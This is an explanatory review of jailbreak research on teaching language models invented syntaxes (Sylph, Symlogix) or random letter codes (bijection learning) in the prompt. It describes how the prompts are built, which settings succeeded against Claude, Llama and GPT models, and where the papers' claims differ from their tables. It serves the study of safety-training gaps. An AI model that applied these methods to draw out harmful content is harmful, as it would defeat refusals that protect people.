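# Jailbreaks that teach a language model an invented syntax, and the tokens they need

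## What does it mean to teach a model an invented syntax in the prompt?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks reword the request, put it in a story, or write it in a familiar encoding. In a smaller group of jailbreaks, the attacker makes up a notation, explains it to the model in the prompt, usually with a few worked examples, and then writes the harmful request in it.

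Researchers study these attacks because rewriting a request in an invented notation changes almost everything about how it looks but keeps its meaning. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in the notation, that is evidence that safety training taught it to respond more to how a request looks than to what it means.

### Tokens, context windows and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words and sometimes single symbols. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it, as *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) explains. To write a reply, it picks a next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

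A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, counting both prompt and reply. Its output limit is the largest number of tokens it may generate in one reply. A lesson in a new notation has to fit into the window along with the request. This was a real constraint in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page now lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists a window of 1 million and an output limit of 128,000. Windows of this size, some 500 times larger than GPT-3's, leave plenty of room for the lesson.

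A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and so picks up English, SQL and much else, including harmful material. Developers then fine-tune it, partly on human ratings of its replies, to recognise and decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism.

This later training relies on a fixed chat format. Special markers separate the standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*), and the model learns to read each part differently. The user's messages may contain anything, including typos, rude words and harmful requests. An attacker who can only type into a chat window has to teach the whole invented syntax in those messages.

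### Learning from the prompt alone

The lesson leaves the model unchanged. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it answers, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that most designs have no long-term memory that a conversation could edit. The attacker therefore has to repeat the lesson in every fresh prompt.

What makes the lesson possible at all is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the first full account of it. They compared three ways of setting a task. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, which the field calls a demonstration or a shot. A few-shot prompt has as many demonstrations as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window.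 Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write the general pattern as

[x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new]

that is, k inputs, each followed by its answer, and then a new input whose answer the model has to supply.

Some of the harmless experiments come close to teaching a notation. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked for a sentence using each one. For the verb "screeg", it produced the past tense "screeghed", which it had not been shown. Ackerman and Panickssery gave their model no instructions, only strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by sixteen words labeling the digits odd or even. The model had to infer the rule from these examples, and in pilot tests it did better with more of them, up to a point.

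Training can also improve this skill. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and Linzen (2025) trained models to produce new uses of a word, replaced by a placeholder, after seeing a few examples. One model, trained this way from scratch on no more child-directed language than a person might hear, learned new words about as well as a large model trained on orders of magnitude more text. Larger models also learn better from demonstrations, at least without this special training. The larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from each added demonstration when removing random symbols from words, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also states that stronger models make better use of demonstrations.

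Brown and colleagues left open how much of this is learning in the ordinary sense. A model may learn a task from scratch as it reads the prompt, or it may recognise a task from its training. They placed tasks on a spectrum between the two, with translation near the "recognised" end and made-up words near the "from scratch" end.

### A toy syntax

Take a notation for asking about capital cities. A prompt that teaches and then uses it has three parts.

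1. A syntax definition, which states the rules: the sign `~>` after a country's name asks for that country's capital, and the answer goes between colons.
2. Demonstrations, in this case two: `Kenya ~>` gives `:Nairobi:`, and `Peru ~>` gives `:Lima:`.
3. A new request in the notation: `Australia ~>`.

The correct continuation is `:Canberra:`. The definition and the demonstrations each supply information the other lacks. Nairobi and Lima are the largest cities of their countries as well as the capitals, so a model that saw only the demonstrations could reasonably answer `:Sydney:`. The definition rules that out. But a definition alone tends to leave details of format unsettled, such as whether a space may follow the colon or whether the answer should repeat the country's name, and an example settles them. Brown and colleagues noted that even a person given a zero-shot prompt, which contains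 no examples, may not know what format the answer should take.

The model has little to learn from the prompt. It already learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia and what asking for a capital means, so only the sign and the colons are new. The notation is near the "from scratch" end of the spectrum that Brown and colleagues described, while the underlying task is at the other end.

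An attack has the same three parts. The definition and the demonstrations can be as harmless as the ones above, and only the final request has to be harmful. In the attack by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, the demonstrations show an assistant complying with harmful requests. The definitions in real attacks are much longer than two rules. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write entire syntaxes, with operators, control flow and notes on error handling.

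The attacker doesn't need to master the invented syntax. A second model, called the attack model, can read the definition and rewrite an English request in the new syntax. The finished prompt then goes to the target model, whose refusals the attacker hopes to bypass.

### Invented syntax, invented code and known format

The toy example is an invented syntax because it has its own operator and sentence form, and the request no longer contains the words "what", "is" or "capital". Two other kinds of disguise look similar, and papers often discuss them together.

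| Disguise | What changes | "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes | Must the prompt teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented syntax | The sentence form | `Australia ~>` | Yes |
| Invented code | The spelling | `whqm is mhe cqpimql of qusmrqliq?` | Yes |
| Known format | The sentence form or the spelling | `SELECT capital FROM countries WHERE name = 'Australia'` | No |

The code above swaps *a* with *q* and *t* with *m*. The result is still an English question, with English grammar and word order, and undoing the two swaps restores the original. Respelling can't turn `Australia ~>` into English, because a reader has to know what `~>` means. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) describes an attack that uses random codes like this letter swap and teaches them to the model in the prompt. The paper distinguishes this attack from older ones that use encodings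 a model has memorised, such as Morse code or Base64.

Those memorised encodings are known formats, and so are SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and JSON, a common way of laying out data. All of them were in the model's training data, so the prompt doesn't need to teach them. Yoosuf and colleagues instead separate "content transformations", which keep the request in ordinary language (rephrasing, role-play, Base64), from "structure transformations", which recast it in another grammar. Their scheme groups SQL with the toy syntax and puts an invented code in the other category. That grouping suits a question about grammar but is less helpful for a question about teaching, since SQL requires none.

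Of the three, only the invented syntax is a new language. An invented code has a new table of letters but keeps English sentence forms, and the letter-swapping cipher is a very old idea. A known format is not new, though an attack that uses one may be. Researchers use the word "novel" more loosely. Yoosuf and colleagues also count Cypher, an existing query language for graph databases, among their "novel" discoveries, so a success rate for a "novel" structure may come from a language that the target model already knew.

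An invented syntax usually borrows some of its parts from existing notations. The toy syntax borrows an arrow and a pair of colons, and a reader who has seen some programming could partly guess what they do. A syntax that a language model writes may borrow much more, because the model draws on the notations in its training text. Inventing a syntax therefore differs only in degree from varying a known one.

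### How researchers measure success

Both the invented-syntax and the invented-code experiments take their harmful requests from HarmBench, a test set Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 510 requests, 400 in text and 110 with images, in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment and copyright. The team started from the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms, and removed or changed those that many people might make for good reasons. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for iterative safety training.

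The two experiments used different parts of HarmBench. Yoosuf and colleagues took 159 "standard" requests, which are short and stand alone, while Huang and colleagues took a test set of 320. The standard requests are modeled on older collections such as AdvBench. When one member of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes with Google on a sample of 20 AdvBench requests, half could be answered that way. The figure was zero for HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background material. A successful attack on a standard request therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but not necessarily that the attacker got anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

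Reading thousands of replies by hand would take too long, so a language model called the judge labels each one as a success or a failure. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, for this job. They count any clear attempt as a success, so a reply that tries to provide a requested malicious program counts even if the code does not work. They chose this standard to measure the target model's safety separately from its competence. Yoosuf and colleagues used this judge and had two people check 100 of its verdicts, with significant agreement.

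Huang and colleagues used a stricter test. They found that a judge model alone marked too many replies as unsafe that were not really harmful, so human reviewers checked those it had marked and kept only replies that were practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. A reply with broken code would pass the first test but fail this one, so the published percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the two attacks.

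Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful attempt ÷ all requests

refusal rate = prompts that the target model openly declined ÷ all prompts sent

The attack success rate is a share of requests, while the refusal rate is a share of prompts, and this difference causes confusion. Suppose a researcher has ten requests and an attempt limit of four different prompts per request (papers often call this the attack budget), and sends all forty prompts. The target model refuses thirty, gives a harmful answer to five, each for a different request, and gives muddled answers to the last five. The attack success rate is 50% and the refusal rate is 75%. Yoosuf and colleagues got a similar result when they ran PAIR, an older attack in which a second model keeps rewording an English prompt, against the small model Llama 3.2 3B. PAIR succeeded on 77%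 of requests, while the model refused 73% of the prompts.

A higher attempt limit can only raise the attack success rate, so a rate is hard to interpret without its limit. Mazeika and colleagues originally defined the rate over single test prompts, which would give 12.5% for the example above instead of 50%. They also found that the number of tokens the target model generates could shift the rate by up to 30% under the cruder scoring methods of earlier papers, which looked for set phrases in the reply. They fixed that number at 512 for everyone.

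A jailbreak attempt can fail without a refusal because the target model may not have understood the prompt, as the five muddled prompts in the example illustrate. This matters more with invented notations than with other jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues sorted the failures they saw into stock refusals, incoherent text such as one word repeated over and over, and short, useless replies that repeat the input and ask how to help. Of these, only stock refusals are a sign that safety training worked.

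Yoosuf and colleagues had the same problem with an ordinary encoding. When they sent encoded English requests to Llama 3.2 90B, the attack succeeded on only 5.4% of them, but the refusal rate was only 8.6%. Most of the time the model neither refused nor answered, and their separate refusal classifier did not count these cases as refusals.

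## What happened when language models wrote the syntax?

In the StructTransform study, Yoosuf and colleagues had language models write two syntaxes and tested both on two models from 2024. Llama 3.2 90B gave harmful answers to most of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the prompts, and the success rate stayed below a quarter until the researchers added other disguises. Two existing query languages, SQL and Cypher, succeeded far more often against Claude than either new syntax.

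This test was a small part of a larger study. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether refusal training, which uses mostly natural language, carries over to requests in another grammar, and most of their experiments use SQL and JSON. They call the work on new syntaxes preliminary and say they kept it small because of cost. Yoosuf and colleagues released the paper in February 2025, revised it in July and published it in September at ESORICS, a European computer security conference. The figures below come from the February version. The published abstract still reports the two headline success rates against Claude, near 90% for a simple attack and above 96% for a combined one. Both match the results for SQL, which has existed since the 1970s and is not one of the new syntaxes.

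### How the attack works

The study assumes an attacker who can send prompts through a chat window or an API but can't see the target model's weights or edit its standing instructions. The attacker may also use other language models for help, which this attack requires twice.

First, a capable model writes the syntax definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a syntax it named Sylph, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one it named Symlogix. Each definition covers the syntax's structure, including its operators, the form of its expressions and its control flow (what to do under which condition). It also gives example queries with responses, and describes features such as optimisation rules and error handling.

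The toy syntax for capital cities would need more than its two rules if it followed this plan. A section on control flow might have a rule that a country with several capitals, such as South Africa, gets all of them in alphabetical order, and a section on errors might have a rule that `Atlantis ~>` gets an empty pair of colons. A reader who only wants the capital of Australia doesn't need these sections, but they make the definition look like the manual of a real programming language.

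Nobody built a program that executes Sylph or Symlogix. The target model writes what such a program would return. Known formats work the same way in these attacks. A prompt with the SQL query for Australia's capital includes no database, so the model fills in "Canberra" from what it learned in training.

Next, the attack model restates each harmful request in the syntax. Yoosuf and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, because GPT-4o and Claude, which had written the syntaxes, refused to restate harmful requests. DeepSeek V3 received the syntax's definition, some instructions, a few worked examples and one request in English.

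Finally, the target model receives the definition and the restated request in a single prompt. Two models therefore have to learn the syntax from their prompts, and an attempt can fail because DeepSeek writes bad Sylph or because the target model misreads good Sylph. The researchers ran into the first problem with known formats. When some of their combined attacks failed, they mostly blamed the attack model's restatements, because the target models gave harmful answers once the researchers wrote better templates by hand.

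The researchers made up to ten attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests. They kept the syntax the same and varied only the restatement, by running the attack model with some randomness. They ran the target models without randomness and capped each reply at 1,024 tokens. The HarmBench judge identified the successes, and the WildGuard classifier identified the refusals.

### Llama answered and Claude mostly refused

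When given the same requests once each in plain English, Llama gave harmful answers to 7.5% and Claude to 0.6% (one of 159). The new syntaxes raised both rates, but by very different amounts.

| Target model | Syntax | Success rate, syntax alone | Refusal rate, syntax alone | Success rate, combined attack | Refusal rate, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | Sylph | 71.07% | 7.17% | 38.36% | 16.6% |
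| Llama 3.2 90B | Symlogix | 85.53% | 8.68% | 80.5% | 1.13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sylph | 9.43% | 83.77% | 48.43% | 11.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Symlogix | 23.27% | 71.95% | 61.64% | 16.35% |

Llama gave harmful answers to 113 requests in Sylph and 136 in Symlogix. It had refused 92% of the requests in English, but it refused fewer than 9% of the prompts in either syntax. Successful requests took about 1.3 attempts on average, so most succeeded on the first restatement.

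Known formats did about as well on Llama as invented ones, with 78.6% for JSON and 76.7% for SQL. The SQL figure may be somewhat low, because Llama sometimes answered SQL prompts with only repeated hyphens.

Only 15 requests in Sylph and 37 in Symlogix succeeded on Claude. Claude had written Sylph, yet it refused Sylph prompts more often than prompts in any other notation the researchers tried on it. Symlogix also did better than Sylph on Llama, so the gap between them probably has more to do with the notations themselves than with Claude having written Sylph.

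These refusals suggest that Claude usually understood enough of a request to recognise it as harmful, because a model that can't follow a notation is more likely to give a muddled reply than to decline. But a restatement can leave telltale words intact, as `Australia ~>` keeps "Australia", so the refusal rate alone can't show whether Claude understood the request or only reacted to those words.

Neither syntax beat an older attack called Jailbroken, which Yoosuf and colleagues ran for comparison. Jailbroken disguises each request in 29 ways that stay within ordinary language, and a request counts as a success if any of them works. It succeeded on 34.0% of requests against Claude and 90.6% against Llama. The invented syntaxes succeeded in far fewer attempts, though, taking just over two on Claude compared with about 14 for Jailbroken.

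### What the extra disguises added

In the combined attacks, the researchers added two older disguises, a text encoding and a role-play, to the syntax. Against Claude, the number of successful requests rose from 15 to 77 with Sylph and from 37 to 98 with Symlogix, while refusals fell steeply. Successes therefore increased about fivefold with Sylph and 2.6-fold with Symlogix, although Yoosuf and colleagues describe both increases as almost threefold.

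It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the syntax. The researchers tested the same disguises on plain English requests only with Llama, where the two together succeeded on 36% of requests. For Claude, the nearest substitute for this test is Jailbroken, which reached 34.0% using 29 disguises, some of them layered. Combined Symlogix reached 61.64% with a lower attempt limit, so the syntax probably contributed something.

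The remaining failures don't show that Claude's safety training held. With combined Sylph, 82 requests never drew a harmful answer, but Claude refused fewer than one prompt in eight. Even if every refusal fell on those 82 requests, and each request used all its attempts, refusals would account for less than a quarter of the attempts on them. In most of those attempts, Claude must have given neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, perhaps because it had misread the prompt.

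The extra disguises made the attack less effective on Llama. Sylph fell from 113 successes to 61. Symlogix fell only from 136 to 128, a drop so small that it might not appear in a second run. After looking at Llama's replies, Yoosuf and colleagues concluded that the model was largely unable to interpret a request through so many layers of disguise, and they saw Claude's higher scores as confirmation.

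This is a reasonable reading for Sylph, because Llama refused only 17% of the combined prompts, so most of the failures need another explanation. It doesn't explain all of them, since Llama's refusals of Sylph prompts also more than doubled. Yoosuf and colleagues write that combined SQL attacks showed the same drop on Llama, but in their tables SQL rose from 76.7% alone to 86.2% combined, and JSON rose from 78.6% to 94.3%. Llama could evidently cope with the extra layers when it already knew the notation. Learning a syntax and undoing the other disguises in the same prompt may have been too much for it.

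A disguise also had little room to help against Llama, because it helps by preventing refusals and Llama already refused fewer than one prompt in ten. Claude refused most of the prompts, so a disguise could help the attacker even if it made the request harder to read.

### Old notations against new ones

The researchers tried a wider range of notations on Claude than on any other model. Besides SQL and JSON, they tested the top four of 15 structures that they had asked Claude to propose and rank. All four were existing notations: the graph query language Cypher and the data formats YAML, XML and Google's Protocol Buffers. The table lists them with the invented syntaxes, in order of success without extra disguises.

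| Notation | Kind | Success rate alone | Refusal rate alone | Success rate, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Known format | 88.7% | 7.9% | 96.9% |
| Cypher | Known format | 82.4% | 20.0% | 96.9% |
| Protocol Buffers | Known format | 27.7% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
| Symlogix | Invented syntax | 23.27% | 71.95% | 61.64% |
| JSON | Known format | 17.0% | 81.0% | 93.7% |
| XML | Known format | 14.5% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
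| YAML | Known format | 12.6% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Sylph | Invented syntax | 9.43% | 83.77% | 48.43% |

On Claude, the two invented syntaxes, Symlogix and Sylph, came fourth and last. SQL, one of the most familiar notations, succeeded on 141 of the 159 requests. A syntax therefore didn't have to be new to succeed often, and on Claude being new wasn't enough. *QueryAttack*, by Zou, Xiao and colleagues, didn't rely on novelty either. It treated language models as databases and translated harmful requests into structured query languages.

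Yoosuf and colleagues suspect that JSON did badly on Claude because earlier collections of jailbreaks contain it, which would have let developers train their models to refuse it. They conclude that safety training on one structure does not necessarily carry over to others, especially distant ones. SQL's score fits that conclusion, but Sylph's fits it less well. Claude refused 84% of the Sylph prompts, even though Sylph did not exist when Anthropic trained this version of Claude. Some of what Claude had learned about refusing must therefore have carried over to a language it had never seen.

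In the table, the kind of notation seems to have mattered more than its age. Both query languages scored above 80%, and all four data formats scored below 30%. This may be because a query is a request for an answer, while a data format describes a record for the model to fill in. However, the pattern comes from six notations, and the invented syntaxes don't fit it neatly. Their definitions contain example queries, yet their scores are close to those of the data formats.

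These comparisons don't isolate the effect of novelty, because SQL differs from Sylph in many ways besides being older. The researchers also chose the notations differently. Claude ranked Cypher among the best of 15 candidates, whereas Sylph and Symlogix are simply what two models produced when asked. An attacker could have a model write dozens of syntaxes and keep the one that works best, so the 23.27% for Symlogix is not an upper limit on what an invented syntax could have achieved against this version of Claude.

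### Claims that don't match the tables

The most misleading mistake is in the paper's list of contributions, where Yoosuf and colleagues describe a method "based on generated syntaxes" and report high success rates, "up to 97% against Claude". That number matches the 96.9% for the combined attack with Cypher, which is a known format. The best result for a generated syntax on Claude was only 61.64% with the extra disguises and 23.27% without them.

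The paper also has smaller errors. The researchers give 80.5% for Symlogix alone in their discussion of Llama, but their table has 85.53%, and 80.5% is the figure for the combined attack one row below. They also write that adding disguises at least doubled the success rate for the formats that Claude had proposed. This is true of YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers but not of Cypher, whose success rate was already too high to double.

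For JSON on Llama 3.2 3B, the text gives a success rate of 86.5% and the table gives 83.7%. The table's figure fits the 159 requests better, since 133 successes would be 83.65%, which matches apart from rounding. No whole number of successes gives 86.5%, as 137 would be 86.2% and 138 would be 86.8%.

### How far the results reach

All of the study's findings about invented syntaxes come from two syntaxes tested on two target models. The syntaxes' success rates on Claude differ by a factor of more than two, so they give little basis for predicting how a third would perform. The researchers didn't report a separate result for either syntax on GPT-4o, but they included Symlogix in a benchmark of eight attacks. They ran the benchmark on several defended models and ran part of it on OpenAI's o1.

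Generalising about stronger models from so few cases is also risky. Yoosuf and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable to changes of structure because they can follow more complicated prompts. The combined attacks with invented syntaxes only partly fit this. Sylph did better on Claude than on Llama, but Symlogix did worse. With the syntax alone, both did far worse on Claude, which the researchers regarded as the best safety-trained of the models they tested. Whether a model answers evidently depends on more than its ability to read the notation.

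Some of the failures may also be due to filters rather than the models' refusal training. Yoosuf and colleagues reached Claude and Llama 3.2 90B through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to whichever company hosts a model. OpenRouter, the host and the developer can each apply their own filters, and the researchers couldn't see which were active.

Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, drawn at random from all the experiments. The judge had counted 62 of those replies as successes, and the reviewers counted 63 and 56. The totals are close, but partly because disagreements over individual replies cancel out. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The reviewers scored 0.637 and 0.588 against the judge, which means they disagreed with it on roughly 17 and 20 of the 100 replies.

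Errors of this size matter most where successes are rare. One mistaken "harmful" verdict in ten attempts is enough to count a failed request as a success. A handful of such mistakes would noticeably change Sylph's result on Claude, which rests on 15 requests, but would hardly affect the result for SQL, which had 141 successes. The paper also has no separate check of the judge on replies to invented syntaxes, and these replies may look quite unlike the ones it was trained to grade.

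Even when the judge's verdict is correct, a reply counted as a success may be useless to an attacker, because a clear attempt is enough to count. Yoosuf and colleagues, who informed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of their findings before publication, tested practical harm in two demonstrations. In one, they used a JSON attack on Llama 3.2 3B to produce 1,000 fraudulent text messages. A classifier trained to catch such messages had an F1 score, which combines missed messages and false alarms, of 0.94 on real ones but only 0.61 on the generated ones. In the other, a combined SQL attack got Claude to write a basic ransomware program. Both demonstrations used known formats. The paper has no similar demonstration for Sylph or Symlogix, so it doesn't show whether a model's answers are as useful in a syntax it has only just learned.

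## What happened when the invented language was a random code?

A random respelling of English jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet far more often than either invented syntax did. In bijection learning, an attack that Huang and colleagues at Haize Labs published in October 2024, the prompt teaches the model a code that replaces some letters of the alphabet with numbers or other letters. The researchers got harmful answers to 86.3% of their requests within 20 attempts each. Symlogix, the more successful of the two syntaxes, reached only 23.27% within ten attempts, even though its judge accepted weaker answers.

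### Two measures of difficulty

A bijection pairs the members of two sets so that each member of either set has exactly one partner in the other. In this attack, the two sets are the alphabet and 26 replacements for its letters. No two letters share a replacement, so anyone with the table of replacements can turn coded text back into English without guessing.

Two numbers describe how hard such a code is. Dispersion is the number of letters, out of 26, that the code changes. Swapping *a* with *q* and *t* with *m*, for example, gives a dispersion of 4. Encoding length is the number of characters that replace each letter, so it is 1 if the replacements are letters and 2 if they are two-digit numbers. The table shows the word "capital" in this swap code and three others.

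| Dispersion | Encoding length | "capital" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | `cqpimql` |
| 4 | 2 | `c 41 pi 90 41 l` |
| 26 | 1 | `dbqjubm` |
| 26 | 2 | `35 41 62 18 90 41 77` |

The code in the third row moves each letter one place along the alphabet, which makes it easy to check, but the codes in the study had no such pattern. The researchers set the dispersion, and a program randomly chose which letters to change and their replacements. On average, a code with a dispersion of 16 changes about 62% of the letters in a text, and one with a dispersion of 8 changes about 31%. With a dispersion of 8, roughly one random code in twelve would leave the word "capital" unchanged.

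Huang and colleagues tested how difficulty affects the attack by trying many settings on two cheap models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, with 35 requests and six attempts at each. The attack worked best at a moderate dispersion. When a code changed few letters, the models tended to refuse, and when it changed too many, they could not follow it. Codes that used two-digit numbers were harder for these models to learn than codes that used letters, and had slightly lower success rates. Replacing letters with Morse sequences or random tokens occasionally worked equally well.

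### How the attack works

The prompt is a made-up conversation. It opens with the rules, which include the full table of letters. In each of the ten demonstrations that follow, a user gives a passage in English and the model repeats it in code. The passages come from essays by the investor Paul Graham. The harmful request comes after a short practice conversation, and both are in code. The target model answers in code, and a program uses the table to turn the answer back into English.

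The researchers wrote the model's replies in the demonstrations themselves and put the rules in the system prompt. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users do either, so this form of the attack needs an API that does.

The passages and the practice conversation are the same in every prompt, except for the code. Early tests showed no benefit from more than ten demonstrations, and even ten make the prompt very long because each contains a long passage twice.

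Unlike the attacks with Sylph and Symlogix, bijection learning doesn't need an attack model, which could refuse or make mistakes. A short program can replace the letters, so only the target model has to learn the code.

A random code also makes it easy to try again. The researchers ran the target models without randomness, so sending the same prompt twice would have been largely pointless, but a new code changes the prompt without changing the request. There are about 23 billion ways to change exactly eight letters by rearranging them among themselves, and far more ways to change sixteen, so an attacker won't run out of codes and a developer can't block them one by one. An attacker could also send all 20 prompts at once, because the attempts don't depend on one another, whereas PAIR requires each reply before it can write the next attempt.

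### How the researchers judged the replies

Target models make typos when they write in the random code, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini correct the spelling of the decoded replies. They verified that this step didn't add content. GPT-4o-mini then judged each reply using HarmBench's instructions. The human reviewers checked only the replies GPT-4o-mini had marked as harmful, so their review could only lower the success rate.

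Human review is especially important when the attempt limit is high, because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. If the judge makes this mistake on one harmless reply in 100, there is about a 33% chance that it will record at least one false success in 40 failed attempts at a request.

### The results on HarmBench

The main experiment used the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set and limited replies to 2,048 tokens. The codes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus used two-digit numbers, and those for the other models used letters. The table also gives the average success rate of one attempt with a random code.

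| Target model | Dispersion | Attempt limit | Success rate, model judge only | Success rate after human review | Average for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 20 | 89.6% | 86.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 20 | 87.8% | 82.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 20 | 87.2% | 78.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 36 | 82.2% | 64.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 40 | 75.0% | 59.1% | 9.7% |

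Human review removed more than a fifth of the apparent successes on the two GPT models, but less than 4% of those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT models had about twice as many attempts, which created more chances for false alarms. They may also have written more replies that were vague.

These success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 46.7% for one attempt, 73.8% for six and 86.3% for 20, so the attack was strong even without repetition. A single code rarely worked on GPT-4o, and most of the 59.1% success rate on that model came from repeated attempts.

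Repeated attempts also helped less than they would have if every request had been equally hard. With a 9.7% chance of success on each attempt, 40 attempts would have succeeded on about 98% of requests. Against GPT-4o, all 40 attempts failed on 131 of the 320 requests. Some requests must therefore have been much harder than others, and using a new code did little to make the hard ones easier.

The codes used on GPT-4o left 18 letters unchanged, so the requests were also still fairly close to English. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model handles badly garbled spelling than of whether it can learn a new language. To save money, the researchers ran their large sweeps of settings only on the cheaper models, so a different code might have worked better against GPT-4o.

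### Random codes against older encodings

For comparison, Huang and colleagues combined eleven earlier encodings into an ensemble, which succeeds on a request if any one of them does. The ensemble succeeded on 20.9% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.8% to Claude 3 Opus and 28.1% to GPT-4o. Bijection learning succeeded two to four times as often, but it had 20 or 40 attempts at each request, while the ensemble had eleven, one per encoding.

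On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the random codes' advantage doesn't depend on the extra attempts, because a single random code did better on average than all eleven older encodings combined. On the other two models, a single random code did worse than the eleven combined, with 23.7% against 27.8% on Claude 3 Opus and 9.7% against 28.1% on GPT-4o. A fairer comparison would give both methods eleven attempts.

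The extra attempts still give an attacker an advantage. An encoding such as Base64 turns a given request into only one string, so if that fails, the attacker has to change something else, whereas an attacker using random codes can always try another code. But having more possible prompts doesn't mean that each one is more effective.

The researchers also tested how well a single code worked across all requests. For each model except GPT-4o, they picked a code that had already drawn a strong answer to an especially malicious request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chosen code succeeded on 50.9% of requests, compared with 46.7% for an average code. Blocking it would have helped little, because almost any other code would have worked about as well. The choice mattered more on Claude 3 Opus, where the chosen code succeeded on 41.8% of requests, compared with 23.7% for an average code.

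These single codes were not clearly better than the prompts of Pliny, a skilled, pseudonymous writer of jailbreaks. For each model, Pliny had published a prompt into which an attacker can paste any request. Those prompts reached 50.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65.9% on Claude 3 Opus, but only 15.9% on Claude 3 Haiku, where the chosen code reached 39.1%.

### Were the more capable models more vulnerable?

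Huang and colleagues published the study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and conclude in that version's abstract that bijection attacks jailbreak more capable models more severely. The main results support this only in part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate, but the small Claude 3 Haiku had a higher rate than Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o-mini had a higher rate than GPT-4o despite having four fewer attempts. The gap between the two GPT models was even wider on a set of 50 AdvBench requests, where the attack succeeded on 88% with GPT-4o-mini and 66% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o-mini had eight more attempts there.

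The claim rests mainly on a separate experiment with 35 requests, in which the researchers varied the difficulty of the code and tested how well each model could still answer exam questions in it. A success rate also doesn't measure how dangerous the harmful answers are, and a more capable model could give fewer but more dangerous ones. The researchers describe the harmful replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as particularly egregious. Across the models, they found that the most vulnerable areas were illegal activity, cybercrime, and chemical and biological hazards. They informed the developers before publication.

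### Why a code may have beaten a syntax

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average random code succeeded in one attempt on twice the share of requests that Symlogix did in ten. Respelling English may be a better disguise than inventing a grammar, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. They used different requests and judging, and bijection learning taught its code much more thoroughly, with ten long translations and a practice conversation.

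A code with a dispersion of 16 breaks up most words in both the request and the reply, whereas a request in Symlogix can leave telltale words intact. This difference may matter. The greater success of the combined attacks on Claude fits this explanation because they added a text encoding, although their role-play may explain some of the increase.

### A made-up script

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) also got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by teaching it a code in the prompt, though a contradiction in their paper, *Tongue-Tied*, makes it unclear how many. They mainly studied fine-tuning, and found that training models on harmless text in languages the models didn't know weakened refusals. In one experiment, they tried to teach the language through the prompt instead, without changing the weights.

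The language was English with each letter replaced, in alphabetical order, by a letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. Greek letters replaced the digits, and symbols such as card suits replaced the punctuation. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this code has a dispersion of 26 and an encoding length of 1. Upadhayay and Behzadan used the same substitution table throughout, so they had no other codes to try. The prompt gave the table in both directions, along with a few harmless questions and answers on subjects such as baking a cake.

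The paper's text gives a success rate of 0% for English requests to Claude, but the table beside it lists 100 under "Unsafe" and 0 under "Safe", which would mean Claude answered every harmful request. For the made-up script, the table lists 57 under "Unsafe", 42 under "Safe" and 1 under "Neutral".

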